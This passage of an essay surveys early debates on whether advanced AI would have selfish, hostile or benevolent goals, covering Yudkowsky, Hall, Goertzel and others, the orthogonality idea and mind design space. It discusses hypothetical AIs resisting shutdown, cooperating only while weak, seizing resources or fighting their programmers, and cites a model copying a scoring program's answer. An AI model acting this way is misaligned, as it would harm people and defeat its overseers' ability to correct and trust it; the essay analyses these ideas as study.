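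Yudkowsky did not think friendliness would work like a set of restraints, so he would have denied that it had to reduce an AI's performance much. He wrote that if it did, a responsible builder should "take the performance hit and be done with it". He also warned that trying to make an AI selfish would not produce anything like a selfish person, whose other instincts keep selfishness within bounds. An AI that valued only itself would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. Yudkowsky's advice is good for careful builders, but Vinge was worried about builders who were not careful.

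### If evolution is the only way to build AI

The pizza argument, that intricate instincts don't appear in code by themselves, doesn't cover AI that people breed rather than write. In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis thought people would have to breed AI, because the human brain has about a quadrillion connections between its neurons and he believed only an evolutionary method could produce anything so complicated. Engineers using this method generate many variants of a system, test them, and make new variants from the best. If AIs evolved as people did, one might expect them to have evolved motives too.

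Yudkowsky replied that selection produces only what it rewards. If someone made many copies of an AI, changed each at random, and kept the best chess players, the AIs would over time develop an instinct to protect their pawns. They would not develop an instinct to protect their own memory, because losing at chess is the only thing that ever threatens it. They would not want to reproduce either, because an AI that wins because it wants to reproduce plays no better than one that simply wants to win, and the simpler goal survives. To get human motives from evolution, someone would have to recreate the pressures that produced them in humans.

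The same example is a problem for Yudkowsky's account of retaliation. Winning starts as a means to reproduction and ends up as a final goal. A reasoning AI was supposed to refuse exactly this change, but blind selection produces it regardless of the consequences. Yudkowsky recognized this danger in the case of evolution. He wrote that evolution destroys any sensitivity to context that the tests do not measure, and that he could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe.

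On this point Yudkowsky was close to de Garis, who expected machines bred in this way to behave too unpredictably for people to rely on them, and did not claim that they would inherit human motives. But Yudkowsky rejected the idea that anyone had to breed them. If an AI has 1,000 units of computing power for improving itself, and testing one change takes 10, it could use 990 units to think up a single change, use 90 on each of ten changes, or make a hundred random changes without thinking. Natural selection has to work at random because it cannot think, but an intelligent machine could choose, and he expected it to choose thinking for all but the smallest pieces of code. He was less confident that people would do the same. Evolution was popular among academics, and he feared that evolutionary projects might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals, enough to make up for an inferior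 method.

Leitl thought evolution would take over whether or not anyone used it as a method. On 27 September 2000 he predicted that the first AI on the network would spread altered copies of itself everywhere, like a computer worm. The copies would multiply faster than people could add computers, so they would have to compete for space, and the less fit would disappear. J. R. Molloy had suggested breeding only from the friendliest AIs, but Leitl dismissed this, arguing that only the first AI to improve itself would matter because it would wipe out all the others before it spread.

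In his answer to Leitl, Yudkowsky asked what goal such spreading would serve. He argued that it would make sense only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare, because it would not help an AI to be friendly, survive or be happy. Leitl, who was thinking of bacteria in a dish, put his view more bluntly two days later. In a message that Molloy quoted, he wrote that making mutated copies is the "lowest common denominator of life".

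Each was partly right. An AI with settled goals has good reason not to make altered copies, since a copy with different goals could become a rival. It can also check its copies for errors more thoroughly than bacteria can. But if even one AI copies itself carelessly, and some of its copies spread better than others, those copies will become more common whatever anyone wanted. Yudkowsky later suggested that a community of Friendly AIs could examine new members for harmful changes and keep some of the original AIs running for comparison. This might well work as long as the Friendly AIs controlled most of the computers.

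### Friendship in return for kindness

Others hoped for a bargain in which people would treat AIs well and AIs would treat people well in return. This idea is attractive because it requires almost nothing of the AI's character. Traders who dislike each other still keep their promises when they expect to meet again, and rival states keep treaties out of self-interest. Molloy, as Leitl quoted him, similarly expected AIs to be friendly to one another because otherwise they would kill each other.

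Yudkowsky agreed that such bargains would work between rough equals. He thought any intelligent AI would see their value whatever its final goal, even if that goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. As long as other people can help it or hurt it, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Once it no longer needs them, that reason disappears, and so does the good behaviour. Years of cooperation with a weak AI would therefore be little evidence of how it would act once it was strong.

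People sometimes stay loyal after a friendship stops benefiting them, which Yudkowsky attributed to evolution. Fortunes change unexpectedly, so someone who drops a friend in trouble may lose a valuable ally later, and people prefer friends who won't desert them. An AI's builders would have to give it that kind of loyalty, because it would not develop it by calculating its own advantage. He saw no reason why loyalty that depended on good treatment would be easier to build than unconditional loyalty. Conditional loyalty was also risky, because an AI that merely felt it owed something to its makers might "pension us off" with 1 percent of the galaxy and keep the rest. He admitted this would be a decent outcome, but thought people could do better.

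This reply has held up better than his others because it barely depends on how anyone builds the machine. It rests on the balance of power, so it would apply equally to an AI that someone had bred, trained or copied from a brain. It means that good treatment is not a safeguard, though it gives no reason to treat AIs badly.

### The four would-be chiefs

People also favour themselves by holding flattering beliefs, which Yudkowsky explained separately from selfish goals. He imagined four equally able people, living twenty thousand years ago, who each want to be chief. One admits he wants the perks. Another wants to help the tribe and says she expects to do as well as anyone else. A third wants to help the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The last also wants the perks, but claims she would be the best chief.

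Nobody supports the man who wants the perks, and the modest woman has nothing to promise. The liar risks being caught because people have evolved to detect lies. The man who overestimates himself wins because he can make impressive promises without lying. In a population like this, selection favours people who make honest mistakes in their own favour and people who seek power while sincerely believing that they are doing it for everyone else.

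Yudkowsky argued that an AI without the evolved machinery for self-deception would be as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. This weakens a common fear that a well-meaning AI would persuade itself that whatever suited it was right. The fear draws on human revolutionaries, who have often taken power to help the people and then kept it to benefit themselves. Yudkowsky immediately added that a fault in an AI is more likely to involve something inside the AI than a tadpole, so faults that make it overvalue part of itself may be more common than others.

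He thought that to breed the human bias into an AI, people would have to put it among others with whom it could cooperate or compete, let it lie to them, and give it something like a face that showed what it really believed. He could not see that happening by accident. However, training on human ratings may supply a little of the bias without anyone planning it. If raters prefer confident answers and cannot easily check them, a system that overrates its own answers can score better than one that judges them fairly.

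### Hostility without rebellion

Given his earlier arguments, Yudkowsky thought it hardly needed saying that machines would not rebel. For millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and the best mates. People therefore evolved to notice when others were exploiting them, to resent it, and to overthrow and replace the chief when they had the chance. Rebellion in this sense involves a burning, hidden resentment. Yudkowsky called it "outright silly" to expect that from a machine with no such history.

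In the same passage, he accepted that an AI whose goals had gone wrong might act in ways that people would consider hostile, and might even try to exterminate them. In a footnote elsewhere in the document, he imagined such an AI deciding whether to strike a bargain with its programmers. It could settle for an equal citizen's share of the solar system, which he put at one six-billionth, or fight, with perhaps one chance in six billion of winning the whole. Most people would take the certain share, because having six billion times as much would not make them six billion times as happy. But an AI might value a share of the solar system in proportion to its size, and then the two options would be worth the same to it. Such an AI could fight its programmers, or try to exterminate people, without holding a grievance against them.

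Yudkowsky said in 2000 that a machine might use people for spare parts. He later wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered on his blog. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could make them from the atoms in people's bodies. Caplan disagreed with Yudkowsky about much else but accepted that AIs are not automatically nice.

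Whether a machine harms people out of resentment or for their atoms affects what anyone could do about it. People can sometimes placate a rebel with freedom, better conditions or a share of power, but a machine that uses people's atoms to make paperclips has no complaint to settle. It might also resist being switched off, because it could make no paperclips afterwards.

### Who writes the goals?

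Yudkowsky answered several questions at the end of the document, including whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's. "What goals?" he replied. "Where would these goals come from?" This argument is strong against someone who expects resentment to appear in hand-written code for no reason.

The argument from complexity is weaker against simple goals. A programmer could write "Keep this machine running" in a line or two, so complexity doesn't rule out selfishness as simple as a bacterium's. Yudkowsky's tadpole argument against this kind of selfishness was that a goal that gets into an AI by accident could be about countless things, and the AI itself is only one of them. That is reasonable if the accident is random, but it fails if something in the way people build the AI consistently favors the same kind of goal.

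Almost everything therefore depends on the premise that programmers decide which goals go into the AI. They would not have to write out every detail, because Yudkowsky expected the AI to learn most of what friendliness involves by asking them about particular cases and their reasons. He thought that even someone who taught it by gut instinct might succeed if the design was good enough. But the programmers had to supply the wish to learn, and they could not let anything else supply a competing wish.

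The developers of today's language models do not have that kind of control. They choose the text and the ratings, and they can test whether the right goals result, but they cannot point to a line of code where they wrote those goals. For such a system, the question "Where would these goals come from?" is no longer rhetorical. The goals could come from the text, the ratings, or a side effect of training that nobody noticed, and a developer has to look for the source in each model.

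## The view that greater intelligence brings benevolence, and the replies to it

Some people who wrote about AI around 2000 expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it, whatever goals its programmers had given it. Yudkowsky had once believed a version of this, but he came to regard it as another case of anthropomorphism. Still, there are better arguments for it than for the fear of a resentful machine.

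### Moral truth and better reasoning

One argument that greater intelligence brings benevolence compares morality to mathematics. When two people get different answers to a sum, at most one is right, and the better mathematician is more likely to be right. If morality is similar, some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and a better reasoner should make fewer mistakes about which ones. Someone who sees that an act is wrong also has a reason not to do it. A fully rational machine would act on that reason, so a machine that reasoned better than any human should also behave better.

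This argument has some historical support. Defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and abolitionists changed many minds by argument. If reasoning improved human morals that much, more reasoning might improve a machine's. Peter Voss, an AI developer, thought that people could derive morality rationally. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he complained that the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had rejected this possibility and failed to see how much high-level intelligence matters to morality.

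The argument works only if moral truths exist, intelligence is enough to find them, and finding them is enough to change what the finder wants. The last requirement looks the hardest to meet, because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. A defender can reply that those people are being irrational, and that a superintelligence would have fewer such lapses.

### Morality as something societies learn

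Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, expressed a similar hope without believing in absolute right and wrong. He compared moral codes to languages because children are born ready to learn them, and because they differ from place to place but have much in common. A code makes people act against their own interests and even against common sense. Societies whose codes happened to help them prospered, and others copied them. In Hall's words, "the codes are smarter than the people are", because over many generations they came to allow for long-term effects that nobody understood.

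Hall expected machines to need morality for the same reason, since they would be intelligent but not all-knowing and would have to deal with each other. He thought that machines left alone would eventually evolve consciences, but only after many societies of AIs had destroyed themselves by fighting. He called building superhuman sociopaths "a blatantly stupid thing to do" and thought people should build consciences into machines from the start.

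In this version, intelligence helps a machine keep a conscience it already has. Hall predicted that a machine as intelligent as its makers would see why it needed a conscience and thank them for it. But he thought a more intelligent machine would escape a rule that simply told it to favour humans, either by finding the loopholes or by reprogramming itself. If people did the job properly, he wrote, "Our machines will be better than us".

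Hall's account explains why groups of roughly equal agents develop moral codes, but it gives less reassurance about who benefits from them. Hall himself pointed out that many successful human codes permitted slavery and treated strangers worse than neighbours. A society of machines could similarly have an excellent code for dealing with other machines that excludes humans.

### Cooperation between unequals

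Mark Waser, who wrote about machine ethics, argued in 2008 that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for societies. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente and had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, explained the idea on his blog in *Ethics as an Attractor* (Goertzel, 2008). A society that almost has ethics will tend to develop it fully, and a society without anything like it is unlikely to survive. Goertzel counted a code of behaviour as ethics only if an agent could do without it and knew that it was helping others in ways it otherwise would not.

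Goertzel agreed that Waser's argument holds for societies whose members have roughly equal abilities. He thought human oppression is unstable because the oppressed are as capable as their rulers and eventually revolt. But if one group were far more capable than the other, he expected members of the same group to treat each other well and the more capable group to exploit the less capable one.

Waser replied in the comments that slavery ended because it was less profitable than cooperation in the long run, not because slaves revolted. Haiti is an obvious exception. Goertzel answered that slavery was the wrong test in any case, since enslaved people had never been much less capable than their owners. He was right about that, and no human society can provide a better test.

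In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall answered this kind of worry with the law of comparative advantage, which shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You give him twelve widgets for all eight doohickeys. Making what you now have would have taken you eight and a half hours on your own, so you have saved half an hour. Joe has saved four hours, because twelve widgets would have taken him twelve.

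The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that you let Joe keep his workshop. If you were a program, you could put a copy of yourself there to make another 64 widgets a day, which is worth far more than half an hour. Comparative advantage shows only that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, not that it is better than taking what he has, which is why traders also need laws or a balance of power. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2001 about bargains with an AI that no longer needs anyone.

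### Compassion as a property of the universe

In *Universal Ethics*, Goertzel (2004) argued that we should expect some kindness from any mind. He described the universe as a collection of patterns that tend to continue once they have appeared, and a mind as a bundle of such patterns. If each pattern tends to preserve itself, a mind will tend to protect other minds that contain many of the same patterns. He thought this explained why people feel most compassion for those who resemble them, and he concluded that some compassion is "natural and inevitable".

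Goertzel saw that if compassion depends on similarity, a machine that has little in common with people will have little compassion for them. He had little hope that an AI of unlimited power would care more than slightly about preserving human beings. His solution was to make sure that the AI had a very large universe to use, so that caring slightly would be enough. That might work if the AI cared about humans at all and had to give up almost nothing to spare them.

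Goertzel had been equally doubtful that machines would discover human morality. In an essay on AI morality, he pointed out that human cultures have very different moral rules even though all humans share the same basic biology (Goertzel, 2002). He wrote that it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AI built on other principles to have the same morality as humans. He therefore wanted builders to supply the values, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky about which should come first. Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to humans as the final goal. Goertzel thought such a specific value would not survive once the AI began to rewrite itself, and preferred to put abstract values at the top, such as creating new patterns and preserving a diversity of them.

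Goertzel admitted that this was intuition. Even if he was right, the values most likely to last would protect people least, since a machine can create a great variety of patterns without keeping anyone alive. He also planned to teach Novamente to value life and happiness, but he thought those lessons had only "a prayer of survival".

### Did people become kinder by becoming cleverer?

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall also argued from human history. Forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have almost the same genes but can live in peace in societies that span a continent. Hall concluded that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter.

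Hall also cited the lower average IQs of criminals and World Bank figures from 2006, which showed that rich countries had $439,063 of wealth per person, about 80 percent of it intangible, such as education and the rule of law. He took this as evidence that honesty is beneficial in the long run and that more intelligent beings are more likely to notice this. He argued that an AI would have further reasons to behave well. It could expect to live indefinitely, so it could not count on dying before anyone found out what it had done. It could also do without anger and the thirst for revenge, which evolved in humans as a crude way of deterring attackers.

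All of this evidence comes from humans. A clever person who stays out of prison has the same social instincts as a less clever one, but is better at getting what those instincts make people want, including friends and a good reputation. Hall's observation that human genes have hardly changed weakens his case, because it means that people had a moral instinct throughout the forty thousand years in which knowledge accumulated. The record therefore cannot show how knowledge would affect a machine without that instinct.

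The improvement has not been steady either. In his earlier paper, Hall called the twentieth century the "Genocide Century" because governments killed millions of their own people. It was also the century of the greatest scientific progress up to that time.

Hall knew that his hopes might fail. AIs could differ in ability much more than people do, which might remove the pressure to return favours. Companies would probably build selfish AIs, and armies would build something equally disturbing. He thought it almost certain that somebody would build a superhuman psychopath within two decades. He still believed that a good outcome was likely if people worked for it, which is a much weaker claim than that intelligence guarantees one.

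### Yudkowsky's argument of 1997

As a teenager, Yudkowsky believed the stronger claim. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed from memory how he had tried to prove in 1997 that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He began by admitting that he did not know whether life had any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that life does have meaning. The expected advantage of building a superintelligence is then

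*p* × (value of building it − value of not building it) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term, which covers the case where life has no meaning, is always zero, so a person deciding what to do can ignore it and act as if life has meaning. Humans have argued about that meaning for thousands of years, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it.

His answer to anyone who feared that the machine would exterminate humanity was that either extermination was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong. This argument leaves out the possibility that the machine does wrong because it is not trying to do right.

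Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had missed that possibility because he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every possible mind was what people mean by "right". The conclusion depends on both assumptions, although the calculation does not include them.

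Philosophers have long objected that no one can derive what ought to happen from facts alone. The young Yudkowsky replied that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. Because things do exist, he reasoned, there must be some way around the problem, probably beyond human understanding and perhaps involving new physics. In 2008 he drew the lesson that people cannot make clever plans to work around gaps in their understanding.

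### How he gave it up

He changed his mind in stages. By September 2000 he was telling the Extropians list that a machine would be friendly only if its programmers made it so. Yet by his own later account, he still treated Friendly AI as a precaution in 2001. He thought people should choose a design they knew would be friendly over one that might not be, but he was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

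Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, traced the final break to a science fiction story he never finished, in which a physical effect forced events towards a particular outcome without any thought. He already had two examples of processes that steer the future, human intelligence and natural selection, but had treated them as opposites. The imaginary effect gave him a third, and he saw that all three were optimization processes, a concept he later used in his 2008 chapter.

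With this new idea, Yudkowsky pictured an AI as a model of which actions lead to which results, together with a utility function, a rule that scores those results. With a different rule, the same machinery would steer towards a different future. He had previously imagined a person inside the machine. It makes no sense to expect a physical effect to reconsider its outcome, but when people hear that an AI has a goal, they picture someone who wants something and might change their mind.

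He then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The design was presumably meant to gather whatever would help with a final goal it had not yet found. If no such goal existed, it would have kept gathering.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works like this. Roko had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves turn into machines that maximize a fixed score, and thought it dangerous to assume that people had to build AI that way. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description but thought the insight still held. It does hold against his younger self's view that intelligence guarantees benevolence, because one possible design that is intelligent but indifferent to morality is enough to refute that view. We can conclude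 less from it about AIs in which nobody can identify a separate scoring rule.

His account of his own past also needs some caution. He said he could hardly bear to reread his old writing and was unsure even of the year of the change, which another commenter placed about a year earlier. But the messages he sent at the time show the same overall change.

### What the 2001 document kept

*Creating Friendly AI* was written midway through this change and keeps part of the old hope. Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was mistaken about what that was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were. If a later researcher found a better philosophy of how to build such machines, the AI would be able to redesign itself to follow it. People would then have more reason to trust the AI's moral judgment than that of its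 makers.

Some moral mistakes are easy for a more intelligent mind to correct because they rest on mistakes of fact. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where politics revolves around which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A machine that found out which side is safer could settle the dispute without any moral insight.

Other mistakes are about the values themselves. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could deal with these as children do when they grow up. Children begin with simple ways of choosing between moral beliefs and use them to find better ways, such as favouring consistency and distrusting views that suit the person who holds them.

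This hope is more careful than that of 1997, because it no longer includes the claim that every mind will reach the same conclusions. Someone has to give the AI roughly the right ways of judging and respect for what its programmers intended. From that start, more intelligence is still expected to lead to better values. But a machine that can reason its way out of its programmers' errors can also reason its way out of something they got right. Yudkowsky asked whether a morality so open to philosophical argument would be more fragile, but he set the question aside while describing the ideal.

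### No universally compelling arguments

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a general reply to the belief that any sufficiently advanced mind must reach the same morality. He began by arguing that a trillion bits can describe about two to the power of a trillion possible minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

This is suggestive but not decisive. Every one of the infinitely many multiples of four is even, so a claim can cover a vast number of cases and still be true. His other argument is stronger because it shows how to construct an exception:

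1. A mind is a physical system, so whenever it accepts an argument, something physical happens in it. Perhaps a transistor switches to +3 volts.
2. Someone could build an almost identical system with one addition, which switches that transistor to −3 volts at the same moment. Yudkowsky imagined a little gray man who climbs out of a trapdoor to do it.
3. The second system hears the same argument and rejects it, without breaking any law of physics.
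4. The same trick works for any argument, so no argument convinces every possible mind.

For an argument to persuade every mind, something that no one had built in would have to stop the gray man. Yudkowsky called this a little blue woman who climbs out of nowhere and strangles him. He concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but depends on the mind that hears them.

He thought people resist this conclusion because they picture a ghost in the machine, a servant who reads the program as a set of instructions and rejects any that seem unreasonable. But there is no servant apart from the program. Even if a designer wrote an AI that reviews its own code, the reviewing part would also be code, and it would apply the standards that somebody gave it.

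Starting from no assumptions does not avoid this either. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One standard rule estimates the chance that the next ball is red by dividing the number of reds plus one by the number of draws plus two, which gives 5/7. A mind with different starting assumptions about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. A mind with no starting assumptions would draw no conclusion at all, so it would not be a perfectly neutral judge.

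### What this leaves to someone who believes in moral truth

Yudkowsky concluded only that whatever makes a moral claim valid, it cannot be the power to persuade every mind. His argument does not show that there are no moral truths, since it applies equally to the claim that the sky is blue. Someone could build a mind that denied this, and the sky would still be blue. He also allowed that some arguments might convince every human with a healthy brain.

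A moral realist, someone who believes in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion, can therefore answer that the mind with the gray man is defective. Nobody doubts arithmetic because a broken calculator gets a sum wrong. The claim at issue is about minds that reason well, and a trapdoor that reverses good conclusions is a fault in reasoning.

The realist has a good argument about what machines will believe. Highly capable machines will accept arithmetic, because a machine that rejected it would build bridges that collapsed, and perhaps they will also know the moral truths, if there are any. But a machine can be indifferent to those truths without being less capable. One that only wants paperclips can know that killing people for their atoms is wrong and use that knowledge to predict who will try to stop it. The realist has to show that this indifference is an error of reasoning,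 and whether it is became part of the later dispute over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

In the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, another of the 2008 essays, Roko suggested a different way of finding shared values. He proposed that some goals might be useful to almost any mind, and that these might be the objective ones. Yudkowsky (2008) replied that two machines can both want to survive and control all the resources in the universe, one to make paperclips and the other to make cheesecakes. Each would still prefer the other dead, because each wants the resources for itself.

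The main limit of the gray man argument is that it concerns possible minds, while engineers do not choose minds at random and have no reason to install a gray man. The argument refutes the claim, which Yudkowsky once made, that a superintelligence must be good. It has little force against Hall, who claimed only that machines made by careful people, in a society that rewards honesty, would probably keep the consciences they started with.

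### Biologists and beetles

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* addresses why hopeful predictions come so easily. Yudkowsky's main example is the biologists, also mentioned in his 2008 chapter, who expected evolution to make animals restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their food. They reasoned that groups that bred too fast would starve and be replaced by groups that showed restraint. But within each group, animals that breed freely leave more descendants than their restrained neighbours, so except in unusual conditions, the restraint disappears long before the group does.

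In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created such conditions in a laboratory. He kept flour beetles in many separate populations and counted the adults every 37 days. In one set of populations he founded each new round from those with the fewest adults, and in another set from those with the most. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults, and those selected for small size averaged 20. Populations that Wade did not select in this way fell from more than 200 adults to about 50, so evolution within the groups was already making them smaller.

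Adult beetles in the small groups not only had fewer young but had also adapted to eat eggs and larvae, the change Yudkowsky emphasized. Cannibalism feeds a beetle and removes competitors of its own offspring, so it can spread within a group without any help from the experimenter. Selection for small groups favored it too. Yudkowsky's account simplifies the results, though. Wade also found changes in fertility, body weight and the time beetles took to mature, so cannibalism was only part of the explanation.

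Even so, the experiment illustrates Yudkowsky's point. When asked how a population might stay small, the biologists thought of restraint, which they would have approved of, and not of eating the young. People discard most solutions they would hate before they notice considering them. Yudkowsky thought, as in the example of the four would-be chiefs, that sincere people persuade better, so humans have evolved to believe that the things they want are really required by other people's goals. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, doubted this part because most people detect lies no better than chance, so a liar should persuade about as well as a sincere person.

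A reader, J. Thomas, objected that cruel solutions do occur to people, since humans have often dealt with scarcity by enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that the biologists had not thought of cannibalism, not that nobody would. His claim is about what decent people think of when they make predictions, and it is a fair warning to anyone who imagines what a superintelligence would do. Someone who pictures an AI with the goal of ending disease will think of cures, but an AI could also end disease by killing everything that can fall ill.

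Wade's beetle breeding most closely resembles AI training when developers reward a result without checking how the AI produced it, as in METR's o3 case, where the model copied the scoring program's answer. But Wade's beetles had no information about what he would have preferred, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and the first solution it tries is often one that a person would have suggested. Developers can also examine its methods and penalize the bad ones. The beetles are therefore a better guide to what happens when only the score counts than to what a trained machine will usually do.

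## The view that intelligence alone predicts no goal

People who expected a clever machine to take revenge, look after itself or become kind were all inferring what it would want from the fact that it would be intelligent. Yudkowsky had answered many of these predictions one at a time in 2001. By 2008 he had a general reply, later refined into the orthogonality thesis. If we know only that a machine is highly intelligent, we can expect it to be good at getting what it wants, but we have no grounds for saying what that will be.

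### A map of possible minds

People often asked Yudkowsky what AIs would be like. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural group, as humans do because they share the same brain architecture. The word "AI" covers a vastly larger range of possibilities than "human" does, so he compared it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

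Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in their complex machinery. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which might be much more intelligent than ours but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains posthuman minds, which are anything a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the map contains minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

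The sphere of possible minds lies within a larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection belongs in that space but outside the sphere, because it produces intricate designs without having a mind. In the version in Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, a slightly larger circle of all biological life surrounds the human one, and the rest of the map is open to AI.

The edge of the sphere of possible minds is vague. Yudkowsky suggested that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, might not count as a mind, since it couldn't recognize itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked for a proof and said he would treat the remark as an opinion until he saw one. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never explained what a mind was. This vagueness doesn't defeat the argument, which requires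 only a large and varied region outside the human dot.

The idea of such a space had already appeared in the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He pointed to the differences between adults and infants, between chimpanzees and mice, and between identical computers running different programs. He expected the space to have "many discontinuities" rather than form a smooth scale or a simple division in two. Sloman told Ball that other researchers had largely ignored his ideas about it. But the AI researcher Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credited him with the phrase and used it to include extraterrestrial minds and minds that could have evolved but never did.

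Sloman was mainly interested in the structure of the space of possible minds. According to Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman proposed surveying what different minds can do and then working out which kinds of program could explain those abilities. Yudkowsky was more interested in the size of the space. His map allows for many strange minds, but it gives no way to measure how different two minds are or how hard either would be to build.

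### Counting the minds

Yudkowsky put a number on the size of the space. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so one bit can distinguish two things, ten bits can distinguish 1,024, and 300 bits can distinguish more things than there are atoms in the observable universe. He considered minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, which is about 125 gigabytes. The number of possible descriptions is roughly

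2^1,000,000,000,000,

which has about 301 billion digits. Each description is a chance for a claim about all minds to fail, and equally a chance for a claim about at least one mind to hold. Yudkowsky therefore advised people not to say that all minds do something, or that none do.

A rule about all minds holds only if something makes exceptions impossible, not just rare. Suppose the rule fails for only one possible description of a mind in 10^100. The total number of descriptions has 301 billion digits, and dividing it by 10^100 removes only a hundred of them, so the number of exceptions still has almost 301 billion digits.

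One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's calculation from the number of possible minds suits properties that depend on a particular bit of a mind's description better than it suits more general ones. However many possible minds there are, none can work out for every computer program whether it will ever stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to almost any "logically consistent property". This is a fair reply, but it makes the number of minds less important, because counting them can't show whether a particular combination of intelligence and goal contains a contradiction. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a very intelligent machine that wants to make paperclips.

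Many different minds could also have similar goals. Yampolskiy proved that there are infinitely many minds by starting with one that has a favourite number and repeatedly making a copy whose favourite number is one higher than the last. These minds differ only in their favourite number, so they could all be equally kind.

A later commenter objected that increasingly intelligent minds would become alike, because they would all need curiosity and have to approximate the same rules of good decision-making. The commenter added that members of an intelligent social species would meet repeatedly, which tends to reward cooperation. The point about curiosity is plausible, since a mind that never looked for information would not learn much. But rules of good decision-making cover only how a mind pursues its goals, not what those goals are. The point about cooperation depends on the machine's history,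 so intelligence alone cannot predict cooperation.

### Petunias and restaurant menus

Yudkowsky wrote that a person might have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. His example of what humans and petunias have in common was ATP synthase, a molecular machine that helps supply cells with energy. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other parts of the cell depend on it that almost any mutation would do damage.

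Phil Goetz, a commenter, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought Yudkowsky's argument for it was invalid. He compared ATP synthase to a piece of Lego, since people can build very different things from the same pieces. He also compared it to the word "the", which appears in every English document and has hardly changed since the seventeenth century. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, he argued, a Russian novel and an English one could have less in common than *Hamlet* has with a restaurant menu.

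One reader asked why two works from different cultures couldn't be that different. Another answered that they could be but usually aren't. A third defended Yudkowsky, arguing that evolution can't easily replace old parts once other parts depend on them, whereas the designer of an AI can start afresh.

Goetz was right about the example. A person and a petunia behave nothing alike despite their shared parts, so shared parts are a poor measure of how similar two minds would be. The point about designers is a better reason to expect variety in AI, although designers also reuse what works. Most of today's language models, for example, are variants of the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

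### Possible minds and likely ones

Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether he thought humans could produce all possible AIs. Humans surely could not, and only the AIs that someone builds can help or harm anyone. People also build AI for human purposes, test it on human tasks and discard versions that seem useless, so the minds they produce may come from a small and unusual part of the range of possible minds.

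Yudkowsky largely accepted this in his chapter. He noted that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will multiply two numbers correctly, yet engineers make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. An engineer who wants a bridge to carry 30-ton vehicles designs a particular bridge that will, without asking whether bridges in general can. He described the task for AI as "choosing into existence" a particular optimization process whose benefits people have good reason to expect. He used the map to argue against predictions about all AIs at once, and did not claim that engineers would pick a point on it at random.

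What is possible and what is likely under a given way of building are therefore separate questions. The chance that a project produces a mind with goal *G* is

Pr(*G*) = the sum, over every mind *m* that has goal *G*, of Pr(the project's method produces *m*).

Suppose 999 of a thousand possible AI designs are dangerous. If a method of building AI produces the safe design nine times out of ten, the chance of a dangerous AI is 10 percent. Another method might produce the safe design only once in a million attempts. Counting designs gives the right probability only if the method is equally likely to produce each of them.

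### The dispute over counting in 2024

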